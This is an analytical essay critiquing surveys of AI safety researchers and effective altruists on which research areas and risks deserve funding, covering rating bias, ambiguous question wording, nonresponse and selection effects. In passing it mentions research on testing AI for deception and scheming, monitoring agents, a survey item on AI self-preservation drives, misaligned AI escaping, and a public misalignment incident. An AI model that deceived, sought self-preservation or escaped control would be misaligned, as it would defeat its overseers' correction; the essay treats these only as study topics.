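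The same method works for tractability, if one assumes that raters disagree about as much on that question. Multiplying the two corrected averages gives a corrected promise score:

| Research area | Importance ratings | Published importance | Corrected importance | Corrected promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.47 | 17.4 |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.29 | 17.2 |
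| Forecasting which abilities emerge | 3 | 5.00 | 4.44 | 16.7 |
| Testing for deception and scheming | 4 | 4.75 | 4.37 | 16.4 |
| Testing knowledge of chemical, biological and similar hazards | 3 | 4.67 | 4.26 | 15.9 |

With the corrected scores, monitoring agents moves from fourth to first, finding hidden capabilities moves from sixth to second, and the hazard tests fall from second to about ninth. The new top two were also among the five areas on which raters agreed most, so they are the most likely to be real favourites. But the corrected scores are too close together for a donor to treat them as a new ranking.

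The correction could easily be too small. In the ten areas with the most disagreement, the standard deviation of the importance ratings ran from about 1.1 to 1.7. If the typical standard deviation in this survey was 1.1 instead of 0.89, the importance scores for forecasting abilities and finding hidden capabilities would both shrink to 4.23. The effect on the tractability scores would be worse, because chance would account for about 95% of the differences between areas, and a donor could learn almost nothing from those scores about where $10 million would go furthest.

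### Every area had its own judges

Specialists rated areas in their own fields, such as evaluations or hardware security, but shrinkage treats each area's raters as a random draw from one large pool of experts. One area may therefore score higher than another because it is better or because its raters were more generous.

The health study by Yoshida and colleagues gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Experts in low- and middle-income countries gave a median total score of 72 out of 100, while those in rich countries gave 57. This did little harm to the ranking because both groups could score the same 205 ideas. If each group had scored a different half of the list, the half scored by the first group would have gained about 15 points only because of who judged it.

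The AI survey was much more like that imaginary version. Its respondents also had a reason to be generous, since the first page of the form stated that the results would help guide funders. The average importance rating was above neutral in 65 of the 76 ranked areas.

O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to stay within their expertise, partly so that any bias towards their own field would be similar across areas and mostly cancel out. They note that they can't check whether it did, because the responses were anonymous and they didn't ask respondents which areas they worked in.

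Some evidence suggests that the bias varied between fields. The three people who rated the general theory of deep learning gave its four areas average importance scores between 2.00 and 2.67, so they evidently weren't promoting the subject they had chosen. If other specialists were less strict with their own fields, theory's low rank is partly due to its raters' honesty. But the theorists may also be right that their work does little to prevent disasters.

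One of the report's main findings, that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, looks weaker because the average respondent rated about ten areas in fields they had chosen. The report calls this finding a strong signal for funders. But if respondents gave an area two such ratings only a third of the time, independently for each area, about 98% of those who rated ten areas would still have at least one that qualified, so the result is what one would expect from people who are moderately positive about their own subject.

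Comparisons within a category are safer, because mostly the same people rated all its areas. Debate between AI models averaged one point more for importance than using AI feedback to train other AI (4.10 against 3.10) and 0.7 more for tractability, with ten people rating each. That difference could help a donor who has already decided to fund scalable oversight. The scores are much less useful for choosing between debate and hardware security (about 14.35 and 14.20), since few people, if any, rated both.

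A future survey could fix much of this with little extra effort by asking everyone to rate the same five or six areas in addition to their own. The team could then see who tends to give higher scores and adjust for it.

### The advice to funders

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that donors with less than $10 million and a horizon of up to two years fund independent tests for dangerous capabilities, tools for scalable oversight, and testbeds for groups of AI agents. They say these areas are highly promising, have strong expert consensus and are short of money. For larger sums over two to five years, they recommend cybersecurity and the security of AI infrastructure.

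The case for testing is the best supported. Some of the tests had only three or four raters, but finding hidden capabilities had sixteen, and the methodology of evaluations, in 14th place, had at least fourteen on each question and very little disagreement. Nobody rated whether the testers should be independent, but the team makes a sensible argument that they should be, because a company that must meet regulatory limits has an incentive to understate what its model can do and may not look very hard for hidden abilities.

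The shortage of money is less certain, because the survey had no question about how much funding each area already had. Of the 31 respondents who prioritised work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main bottleneck. The report also mentions $25 million in grants from Open Philanthropy for testing AI agents on realistic tasks.

The recommendation on scalable oversight doesn't follow from the ranking, because the five areas in that category came 32nd, 43rd, 47th, 63rd and 69th. The team may have been thinking of monitoring AI agents, which came fourth but belongs to another category. A donor who took the advice literally would pass over agent monitoring and fund work that respondents rated average or worse.

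The recommendation on groups of agents does follow from the ratings, but at most seven people rated each of those areas, and they were probably mostly the same people each time.

The advice on security rests on the team's own assumption that more money over a longer period would bring progress. Respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much on, say, access control, but they didn't say that $100 million over five years would. The assumption is plausible, because secure hardware is expensive and slow to develop, but progress might also depend on AI companies changing how they operate, which a donor can't buy.

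In their comments, some respondents also raised concerns that the scores can't reflect. One worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help developers make AI more capable, which would cancel out the safety benefits. Respondents were concerned that tools for monitoring AI agents overlap with ordinary surveillance, and wanted donors to favour projects outside direct government control.

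The team asked readers to treat the results as directional and as one piece of evidence among many. They also warned that the field had already changed by publication, because new models that reason at length before answering had raised problems not on the list.

IAPS soon cited the survey as one of its qualifications for recommending goals to the White House science office for a national AI research plan. One of the four goals in its *Response to OSTP RFI*, monitoring adversaries' AI capabilities, wasn't among the survey's 105 areas.

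Two weeks after the survey came out, Kraprayoon (2025), who co-wrote it, made a stronger claim in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, telling US policymakers that recent research had found "substantial expert consensus" on priorities in three fields. Kraprayoon presumably meant the survey, because the descriptions of those fields closely follow its categories. But one of the fields, the security of AI hardware and infrastructure, contained four of the ten areas on which the survey's respondents disagreed most.

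## Where invited leaders would send more resources, 2026

The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked which political and research work should get more or fewer resources than it gets now. O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and did not ask how much money each technical area already received.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the summit, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on existential risk. Attendees filled in the survey in February, before the event, and the organisers published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, wrote most of the report on the results, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.

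The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and the mean was 34%. These figures cover every cause, not only AI, and respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought this might not make the future bad.

The median respondent also gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not it was actually being used to do them.

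### More for human takeover

The organisers asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources, "on the current margin", to each of several risks and fields. Respondents answered on a scale from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2).

AI-enabled human takeover had the highest average, at +0.78. In this scenario, a person or group uses AI to seize power, which could lead to a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more of the field's resources to go to work on it. "Better futures", work on making the long-term future good rather than only ensuring survival, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the worry that started the field, averaged −0.14.

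One respondent argued that human takeover should get more attention than AI-assisted bioterrorism. National security agencies will probably deal with bioterrorism in the near term, so the community can leave more of that work to them. It can't leave authoritarian takeover to those agencies, because they are a likely source of it. Another respondent thought politicians and the public might find the threat of takeover easier to understand.

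Surprisingly, the average response for misaligned AI was negative, though very close to zero. The 59 responses added up to eight points below zero, so the average would have been zero if eight people had each answered one step higher. Respondents were also split, with those who expected AGI by 2032 leaning towards more resources and those who expected it later leaning substantially towards fewer.

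The division between the groups is imprecise, though. Several respondents said they gave later dates because the definition of AGI included physical jobs. One would have named a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The organisers divided the groups between 2032 and 2033, next to the median answer, so a shift of even one year could have moved quite a few people to the other group.

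It is unclear why people who expect AGI later want less spent on misaligned AI. In memos for the summit, some attendees wrote that alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in recent models. Others wrote that current models were misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous in more capable systems. If the optimists also tended to expect AGI later, that would explain the split, but the published results don't show whether they did.

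### Tenth of fourteen

The organisers also asked which sub-fields it was most important to give "significantly more resources". The 58 respondents could each pick up to three from a list of 14. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy (trying to influence AI companies) and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people.

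The leaders answered a question about marginal value, so their picks don't show that they have stopped thinking technical research is important. Someone who considered it the most valuable work in the field could still give all three picks to work that has hardly started. One respondent wrote that all the risks on the list were extremely important and deserved much more support, so the answers mostly reflected which ones seemed most neglected.

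Some evidence suggests that technical research is better supplied, at least with people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviews about three years of writing on hiring in the field, describes strong pipelines for young technical researchers and weaker ones for policy and governance.

Respondents could also pick only three options, so the survey would not have recorded the view of anyone who ranked technical research fourth. If everyone had picked three at random, each option would have received about 21%, so technical research's 15% is lower than chance but far from a rejection.

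Still, the low rank shows that few of these respondents thought technical research should be first in line for a large increase in resources. Only about nine people chose it, even though the way the options were grouped should have helped it reach the top. Supporters of interpretability, evaluations and other technical work could all tick the same option, while supporters of political work had to divide their picks among at least four.

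One respondent chose sub-fields that would help prepare for a serious crisis that humanity survives and that shows everyone the danger. The response to such a crisis might depend heavily on its first days, so the respondent wanted the groundwork in place beforehand. Later in 2026, Ollie Rodriguez, who organises AI events at CEA, thought something like this had happened. Rodriguez wrote that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face, along with a wave of related security incidents, seemed to be the public display of misalignment that an earlier forum post had described. Many people in AI safety had responded, but Rodriguez thought they might have been better prepared if more of them had read the post.

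This is one organiser's impression, but it gives some support to the case for preparation. It is also a reason to treat the February results as dated, since people who saw AI systems misbehave in public during the year might now want more resources for misaligned AI than they did then.

### A bigger budget or the same one?

The most damaging criticism of the survey is that attendees may have read "on the current margin" in two ways. A commenter named Jan, probably the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, raised this in the discussion below the results and called the question somewhat confusing. Jan guessed that some attendees imagined the whole field growing and wanted more of everything, while others imagined a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another.

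Two people with the same priorities could therefore give opposite answers. Suppose they both think 50% of all spending should go to misaligned AI, 26% to human takeover and 24% to everything else. The amounts below are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Risk | Spending now | Ideal if the total grows to 150 | Ideal if the total stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 60 | 75 (more) | 50 (less) |
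| AI-enabled human takeover | 10 | 39 (more) | 26 (more) |
| Everything else | 30 | 36 (more) | 24 (less) |

A leader who thinks misaligned AI should get a smaller share of resources could answer "more" if they imagine the total growing, or "less" if they imagine a fixed budget. If all 59 respondents had held this opinion, and 33 had answered "less", 25 "more" and one the middle option, the average would have been −0.14, the same as the published figure. So a donor can't tell from that figure alone whether leaders wanted to shrink the work or expand it more slowly than the rest.

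The result for human takeover is much more reliable, because in the example it gets more money under both readings. The wording is also unlikely to explain the split by expected date of AGI. People who expected AGI after 2032 would have had to be much more likely to imagine a fixed budget, and there is no obvious reason why they would be. The two groups probably do disagree, even if the exact average means little.

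The organisers could check how much the ambiguity mattered by looking at each person's full set of answers. Someone who marked nearly everything "more" was presumably thinking of a growing field, while someone whose increases and decreases roughly cancelled out was presumably thinking of a field of fixed size. The organisers could then report the two groups separately.

For a donor with new money, the order of the risks is more useful than whether each one has a plus or minus sign, because a new gift to work on human takeover doesn't take anything away from alignment research. A foundation deciding which existing grants to renew has something much closer to a fixed budget, so it would need to know how many respondents really meant "less".

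Other surveys have avoided the problem by adding a few words. In July 2026, CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* included the statement on astronomical suffering on which its panel and forum voters disagreed. A footnote specified that the statement was about where the next dollar is best spent, not which area is more important overall. Respondents therefore had to choose, since the dollar can go to only one of the two areas.

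But a forced choice between two areas helps only if they call for different work. One voter in the CaML poll commented that worries about astronomical suffering mostly don't call for different actions, and doubted that much alignment work was especially aimed at them. The summit's categories have a similar weakness. One attendee named information security as one path to avoiding takeover, and better security could plausibly make it harder both for people to steal a powerful AI model and for a misaligned one to escape, so a donor could fund it without deciding which kind of takeover is more neglected.

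### What attendees had read

Jan also objected that the organisers had produced an echo chamber. They had invited people partly because of their views, given them memos by some of the most prominent people who held those views, polled them, and then presented the result as what leaders in AI safety think. Several widely read memos had urged the community to prioritise the risk of AI-enabled human takeover, which then came first in the poll. Jan found the survey useful in some sense, but guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

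Replying for the organisers, Rodriguez agreed that the agenda had included talks on human takeover, that some of the most popular memos had stressed it, and that some people had taken the survey after reading both. But Rodriguez said the organisers had chosen which memos to highlight only at the start. They soon let attendees' votes decide, and memos about the dangers of AI that does what its owners want received many votes, while some of the organisers' picks received fewer. Rodriguez didn't have complete data but thought many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda.

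The votes are weak evidence against an echo chamber. Attendees may have voted for those memos because they already agreed with them or because the memos had just persuaded them, and only the first would clear the organisers of having planted the idea. The timing is a better defence. If the organisers know when each person submitted the form, they should be able to test it by comparing answers from before and after the memos appeared. Similar support for work on human takeover in both groups would largely answer the objection.

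If the same few memos convinced most of the 43, their answers are no more independent than those of AE Studio's volunteers, even if each person had good reason to be convinced. A donor would then do better to read the memos and judge the arguments.

The worry about human takeover has support from outside the summit. The specialists Saeri and colleagues surveyed also put concentration of power first, though narrowly, so the summit's reading list is less likely to have created the concern.

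### Who counts as a leader?

Rodriguez had also agreed that the guests leaned towards one set of views, and thought this fair for an event about existential risk. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this missed Jan's point, because people from several schools of thought care about existential risk but disagree with the one that dominated the summit. Ngo listed five: the people around MIRI, those who want to pause AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, those who study interactions among many agents and whole societies, and those around Anthropic. An attendee estimated that two and a half of the five had been "decently" represented.

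The survey's categories may have put some of these schools of thought at a disadvantage. For example, its list of risks and fields had no separate entry for a pause in AI development. One respondent wanted to add one and rate it "much more", arguing that a pause would be hard to achieve but that every plan for going ahead at full speed looked fragile.

Ngo was more concerned about averaging than about who was invited. Ngo thinks only a few people in each school are really thought leaders, and any meeting as large as the summit mixes their answers with those of many others. Averaging can therefore hide their views. If five leading thinkers had all answered "much less" on human takeover and the other 54 respondents had averaged 1.04, the published average would still have been +0.78.

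Ngo suggested that a better test of diversity would be whether the organisers had invited each school's strongest critics of the consensus, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky for MIRI or Dan Hendrycks for academic machine learning. Ngo did not know the full guest list but expected the summit to get a middling score.

The organisers' description of the respondents as "leaders and key thinkers" seems too grand. When CEA announced the 2023 summit, for about 160 people, it said it was not trying to gather the people doing the highest-value work. A committee of eight chose some of the guests, partly for how helpful they could be to other attendees, and about 25 other people recommended contacts who might be less well known. The rules may have changed by 2026, but if they were similar, some of the 59 respondents were there to meet leaders and were not leaders themselves.

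The less famous attendees may well have been the right people to ask about practical shortages. The founder of a school of thought is not necessarily the best judge of where more resources would help. Someone who runs a policy group and has spent six months failing to hire a director may know more. Ngo's objection is strongest on questions such as whether to pause AI, where a donor needs to hear the best case from each side and a handful of long interviews would be more informative than an average of survey answers.

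### Which talent is missing?

According to the organisers' summary of the memos, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacks talent more than money. They did not vote on this, but it affects how a donor should read the votes they did cast. "Resources" can mean people or money, and a respondent who wants far more good people in policy work may doubt that another million dollars would produce them. Ngo has argued this more strongly elsewhere, writing that "you can't buy talent". One reader of the survey asked which talents were missing.

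Justen, Base and Li put that question to AI safety experts in 2023. Base, who changed surname to Rodriguez in 2025, was involved in organising both surveys. According to the index page *Meta Coordination Forum 2023*, they produced the poll for people invited to that forum, a meeting of those who run effective altruism's shared institutions. They wrote to 54 experts at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and GovAI, and 19 replied. They advised readers to treat the results as the views of experts whom experienced CEA staff know well.

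The experts said whether they wanted more or less outreach to various groups "on the margin". The instructions were more careful than those for the 2026 question on risks. Respondents were to assume the outreach would be good, consider how hard each group was to reach, and try to give no more than four groups the top rating, a limit that discourages people from asking for much more of everything.

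Information security experts came first overall, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Justen and colleagues also compared the 11 respondents who worked on governance with the 11 who did technical work, three of whom did both:

| Place | Governance respondents | Technical respondents |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information security experts | Information security experts and machine-learning doctoral students (tied) |
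| Next | Current policymakers | Current policymakers and academics in machine learning or computer science (tied) |
| Then | Machine-learning doctoral students and graduate policy students (tied) | |

Each group showed only a slight preference for more people like themselves. Technical respondents put policymakers near the top, and governance respondents put doctoral students in machine learning there. There is no sign of the two professions competing for recruits, though the team warned that with so few people in each group, the exact order could easily be chance.

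The same experts also said what share of effective altruism's money and talent should go to AI safety over the next one to two years. For this question, the team told them to assume that the current share was 30%. Asking for a share of 100% avoided confusion between a fixed budget and a growing one, and the starting point made it clear that an answer of 50% meant an increase. Answers ranged from about 20% to about 100%. One respondent suggested 25% because the current marginal use of resources wasn't very exciting, but wondered whether better uses might turn up and justify more than 30%.

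The experts of 2023 wanted more senior people, and some of the summit's attendees evidently still did in 2026. One attendee thought it much more important to recruit experienced people, who could start and lead competent organisations and bring their contacts, than more juniors. The same attendee thought most existing fellowships served as internship programmes for the AI companies, which was fine but not enough. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor juniors.

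If they are right, a donor who wants to expand a training programme should first ask who will supervise the extra trainees. Money may do more good if it pays experienced security engineers or civil servants to change careers, but they are harder to find and may need years of guaranteed salary before leaving a secure job.

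## Who was asked and who answered

The survey teams found respondents in different ways, so a well-known AI safety researcher might have had a chance to answer only one of the surveys. The table compares the main surveys and a few smaller surveys about related questions.

| Survey | Where the names came from | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios, 2020 | Leading safety and governance organisations, plus independent researchers | 135 | 75 | 56% | MIRI staff (one known respondent) |
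| Overall risk, 2021 | Staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and several other organisations | About 117 | 44 | 38% | People outside those organisations |
| Goals for AI governance, 2022 | People who knew about AI governance | 229 | 107 | 47% | Technical researchers who don't follow governance |
| Talent needs, 2023 | Experts whom CEA staff knew | 54 | 19 | 35% | Experts whom CEA staff didn't know |
| Interviews, 2023–24 | Mostly senior people who were easy to reach | Not given | 17 | Cannot be computed | MIRI staff; people who doubt that AI is an existential risk |
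| Research directions, 2024 | Forum posts | Open to all | About 125 | Cannot be computed | Google DeepMind and MIRI staff (neither is on the list of employers) |
| Value of people and projects, 2024 | A link on a blog | Open to all | 61 (50 kept) | Cannot be computed | People who don't read the blog |
| 105 technical areas, 2025 | Mostly authors of key papers | 515 | 53 | 10% | Governance specialists; people with unpublished work; raters for privacy and fairness |
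| AI experts' beliefs, 2025 | Mostly authors at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | Safety researchers outside one fellowship |
| Summit, 2026 | Guests who agreed to publication | Not given | 59 | Cannot be computed | Some schools of thought; guests who kept their answers private |

The four highest response rates all come from short lists, mostly of people in the organisers' own circles. People are more likely to answer an email from someone they know, so a high response rate can be a sign that the organisers mostly asked people they knew.

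Even the two 10% response rates are rough. O'Brien and colleagues mention that invitees may have forwarded the form, so some of the 53 respondents may not have been among the 515 people invited. Field, who ran the survey of AI experts' beliefs, also can't be sure that every respondent heard about it by email.

### What the missing answers could hide

One way to handle missing answers without assuming anything about them is to count them all as "no", then all as "yes". The true share of "yes" among everyone invited must lie between the two results, which statisticians call worst-case bounds.

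In 2020, 52 of the 75 respondents (69%) had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario. Another 60 people didn't answer, so the share among all 135 could be anywhere from 38.5%, if none of those 60 had lowered it, to 83%, if all of them had.

In the 2025 survey of technical areas, 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. But about nine in ten of the 515 people asked didn't answer. Judging from the answers alone, the share of all 515 who would give at least one area that rating could be anywhere from 10% (52 ÷ 515), if none of the nonrespondents would, to 99.8% (514 ÷ 515), if all of them would.

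The extremes are believable only if people's reasons for not answering are closely connected with what they would have said. It is hard to think of such a connection for the 2020 survey. Most of the 60 people who didn't answer were probably busy, and busy people are about as likely as anyone else to have changed their minds about one scenario. The majority would disappear only if at most 15 of them (25%) had lowered their estimate, compared with 69% of the people who answered, and being busy doesn't explain a gap that large.

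The lower extreme for 2025 is not believable either. It would require all 462 people who didn't answer to think that no area they knew was both important and worth another $10 million, yet most of them had written a key paper in one of the areas. But 98% is probably too high. O'Brien and colleagues promised on the form that the survey would help guide funders, so people who thought more funding was pointless had little reason to fill it in. Sending the first invitations on 21 December did less to bias the result, because people who missed them due to the holidays probably held much the same opinions as everyone else.

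Bounds that assume extreme answers from people who didn't reply should be taken more seriously when the topic itself may put people off replying. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in philosophy of AI and other very speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical AI research put it at around 7%. If sceptics also tended not to reply, as Alexander warned they might, the overall average was too high, by an amount that can't be worked out from the answers.

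A survey team can adjust for nonresponse if it knows something about the people who didn't answer. In *What's Worth Knowing?*, Andre and Falk (2021) asked economists what their profession should study. They invited 53,779 published economists and 9,441 doctoral students, and only 15.6% took part. They had the published economists' publication records, so they could see which groups were underrepresented. In the main sample, 54% of respondents worked in Europe, compared with 40% of the economists invited, and finance made up 11% of respondents' publications, compared with 18% for those invited. They then gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups.

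O'Brien and colleagues could apply a simple form of weighting because they know whom they invited. For example, they could check whether academics were as common among the 515 people they invited as among the respondents. Weighting wouldn't fully correct for who answered, because two people with identical careers can hold opposite opinions and only one may answer.

### Why people enter the field

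Even if every AI safety researcher answered, the surveys would still reflect only the views of people who chose to work on AI safety, many of them because they thought AI was dangerous.

Suppose 10,000 people hear the arguments and 1,000 of them come to think a catastrophe is likely. If 20% of those 1,000 go into AI safety, and 1% of the other 9,000 do, the field will contain 200 people who think a catastrophe is likely and 90 who don't. In this invented example, 69% of researchers think a catastrophe is likely, compared with 10% of everyone who heard the arguments.

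AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes the same effect among people who build AI. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field, so AI Impacts thought that experts' forecasts of human-level AI were probably too early, perhaps by decades. AI has since advanced so fast that this concern now looks misplaced, and people who enter a field because of a belief may also be right about it.

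In a survey of AI researchers in general, with more than 4,000 respondents in over 90 countries, only 3% gave existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. However, someone whose greatest worry is misinformation may still think extinction quite possible.

Field asked about more specific beliefs. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages:

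| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
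| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The three groups disagreed most about whether people could switch off a badly behaved AI and how soon AGI might arrive. All three agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and people in industry were the most likely to disagree that safety work is a waste of time. Many outsiders evidently approve of safety research without sharing the beliefs that lead people to make a career of it.

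All nine of the safety researchers' published averages are multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Their 9.3% share of the sample suggests about ten people, but the percentages for the different careers fit a total of 86 answers, which would make eight. The gap on self-preservation could disappear if one person changed their answer, while the gap on switching AI off would remain even if two did.

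Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. For example, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. But the scepticism may have come first, since people who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and opinions barely changed whichever one they read. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main reason for their scepticism, the warnings would probably have had a clearer effect.

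This kind of selection may do little harm for a donor who already thinks AI is dangerous and wants to compare two technical directions, because the people it excludes mostly have no opinion about either. It matters much more to a donor who is still deciding between AI safety and malaria nets.

### Rating one's own work

People also choose which direction to work on within the field. Someone who thinks interpretability is promising is more likely to work on it, and after five years has good personal reasons to keep believing that.

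The first of these effects can make specialists too optimistic even if nobody is biased at the start. *The Quality of Expertise*, a theoretical paper, argues that if people's initial guesses about the impact of their work are right on average, the optimists will be the ones who choose to research a question. Suppose a direction deserves 5 out of 10, and five newcomers guess 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the two with the highest guesses take it up, its specialists will rate it 6.5 on average, although the average of all five guesses was 5.

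Andre and Falk asked economists to divide 100 points, representing a year's published research, among 19 topics. The economists strongly favoured the topics they worked on themselves. Because everyone divided points among the same topics, Andre and Falk could compare specialists' opinions of a topic with other economists' opinions of it.

Specialists can also be too optimistic about their field. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, studied German (1993) and Austrian (1998) surveys about future technology. The experts who rated their own expertise highest tended to be too optimistic, partly because they underestimated how hard it is to implement a technology and get people to use it. The bias was stronger in business than in universities or public administration. Tichy recommended panels that mix top specialists with less specialised experts, whereas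 O'Brien and colleagues left most areas to the people most likely to be enthusiastic about them.

*Self Interest and Scientists* (2016), a study of Russian and Japanese experts, found that in some circumstances their answers changed over time in ways that consistently favoured their own interests. This is a reason for some caution about surveys that question experts in several rounds, such as the one by Saeri and colleagues, although experts have less to gain from how a risk is rated than from how their own research is rated.

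Nobody seems to have published a comparison like Andre and Falk's for AI safety, and the anonymous answers from 2025 can't be used to make one. The closest is the comparison of technical and policy people in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, but a preference for policy over technical work is much broader than a preference for one's own agenda.

Researchers' high ratings of their own direction contain some information for donors if the researchers examined several directions and chose the one they liked best, but none if they like it only because they work on it. A training programme could test this by asking newcomers to rate every direction before they choose one, and again two years later. The answers of those who had since left a direction would be especially useful.

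### Who gets paid to be a researcher

For its donation, AE Studio counted only people with grants as alignment researchers, and it is hard to do research for long without funding. Funders' past decisions therefore affect who is around to answer a survey about what to fund next.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its author listed AI safety organisations and estimated how many people worked at each from team pages, LinkedIn and published research.

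Organisations listed under interpretability had about 120 staff, compared with eight at active organisations listed under agent foundations, which is theoretical work on how rational agents reason. If they all voted for their own subject, interpretability would win by fifteen to one. The categories are crude, and all 40 people counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability, but it would still win by ten to one without them.

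If funders turned down most of the theorists who applied in 2022, some would have found other jobs, leaving fewer to rate theory highly in a 2024 survey. A donor who avoided theory because of its low rating would partly be copying the earlier funders. The earlier funders may have been right, but the survey couldn't provide independent evidence of that.

The count of researchers is probably too low. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that the author had also raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true number of technical researchers in 2025 might therefore be one and a half to two times the estimate. The author replied that part of the revision came from a new method, which applied each organisation's present size to every year since its founding. That makes the second reader's calculation less convincing,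 but the count also misses people who spend only part of their time on safety.

If the total of 1,100 is about right, the 59 summit respondents were equivalent to roughly 5% of the field. AE Studio's 125 respondents would be about a fifth of the technical researchers, though some were probably students or newcomers who aren't in the count.

A small random sample of the field can be useful. With 50 people out of 1,100, the result of a yes-or-no question would usually be within about 14 percentage points of the true figure, and with 125 it would be within about 8. But none of the surveys in the table used a random sample, so these margins don't apply to them.

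A future survey could invite people from a list of researchers in the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists more than a hundred organisations, and their team pages would supply many of the names. O'Brien and colleagues are considering paying respondents in future surveys. Paying 200 people $100 each would cost $20,000, which is very little compared with the grants their answers might influence. The survey team should also invite people whose grant applications failed, but it would need the funders' help because only they know who those people are.

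## How question wording changes the ranking

The surveys disagree partly because the teams asked different questions, so better samples would not have removed every disagreement. AE Studio and Rethink Priorities both asked effective altruists to compare AI risk with other causes, which provides the best natural comparison of question wording. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was. It also asked alignment researchers how promising each research direction was, so any doubts about the wording apply to that ranking too.

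### Promising, or a priority?

In an AE Studio survey in early 2024, about 250 effective altruists rated causes from 1 ("very unpromising") to 5 ("very promising"). Global health, animal welfare and research on how to choose between causes received the highest ratings. AI risk averaged 3.84, slightly below "somewhat promising". Respondents had expected other effective altruists to rate AI risk near the top, with an average of 4.43.

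Rethink Priorities had asked roughly 3,000 effective altruists in late 2022 "how much you think each of these causes should be prioritized by EAs". The options ran from no resources at all to "top priority". About a year later it asked some 600 people what percentage of resources each cause should get. Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, reported both sets of results:

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
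| AE Studio, 2024 | How promising is each cause? | Global health and animal welfare ahead of AI risk |
| Rethink Priorities, 2022 | How far should each cause be prioritised? | Global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity on top; AI risk first among the highly engaged |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023–24 | What share of resources should each cause get? | Global health 29.7%, AI risk 23.2%, farmed animals 18.7%, other existential risks 16.0%, wild animals 5.1% |

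A researcher from Rethink Priorities told AE Studio that its finding about AI risk seemed overstated. AE Studio first attributed the difference between the two organisations' results to their samples. It had sought only people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and it thought Rethink Priorities had surveyed a much broader group. The researcher replied that the broader group included more than 500 people who worked for effective altruist organisations and that they gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. Moss and Schmiess had found in 2020 that support for causes aimed at the long-term future rose with engagement. A sample of very active people should therefore have rated AI risk higher than the movement as a whole did, but AE Studio's sample rated it lower.

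AE Studio also pointed to the wording, since people can call every cause very promising but can't sensibly call every cause the top priority. The researcher agreed this could explain some of the gap, and suggested "promising" might make people think of something young and undeveloped. That description could fit animal welfare, but it hardly fits global health, one of the movement's oldest and largest causes. AE Studio eventually said it would give Rethink Priorities' results more weight as a guide to action, because the samples were larger and the questions about resources more precise.

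The percentages partly support the wording explanation. Farmed and wild animals together got 23.8%, so the order was global health, animals, AI risk, much as in AE Studio's survey. The overall pattern was the same among the highly engaged, who had put AI risk first in 2022. But the respondents were different people a year later, and listing animals twice may have raised the total for animals. The list of options also matters in the other direction, since AI and other existential risks together got 39.2%, well ahead of global health.

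Differences between the samples may still explain part of the gap. AE Studio's survey drew people from almost every cause area on its list, and may have included an unusually large number who worked on animal welfare. Its data are public, so somebody could check whether the result holds after adjusting for each respondent's cause area.

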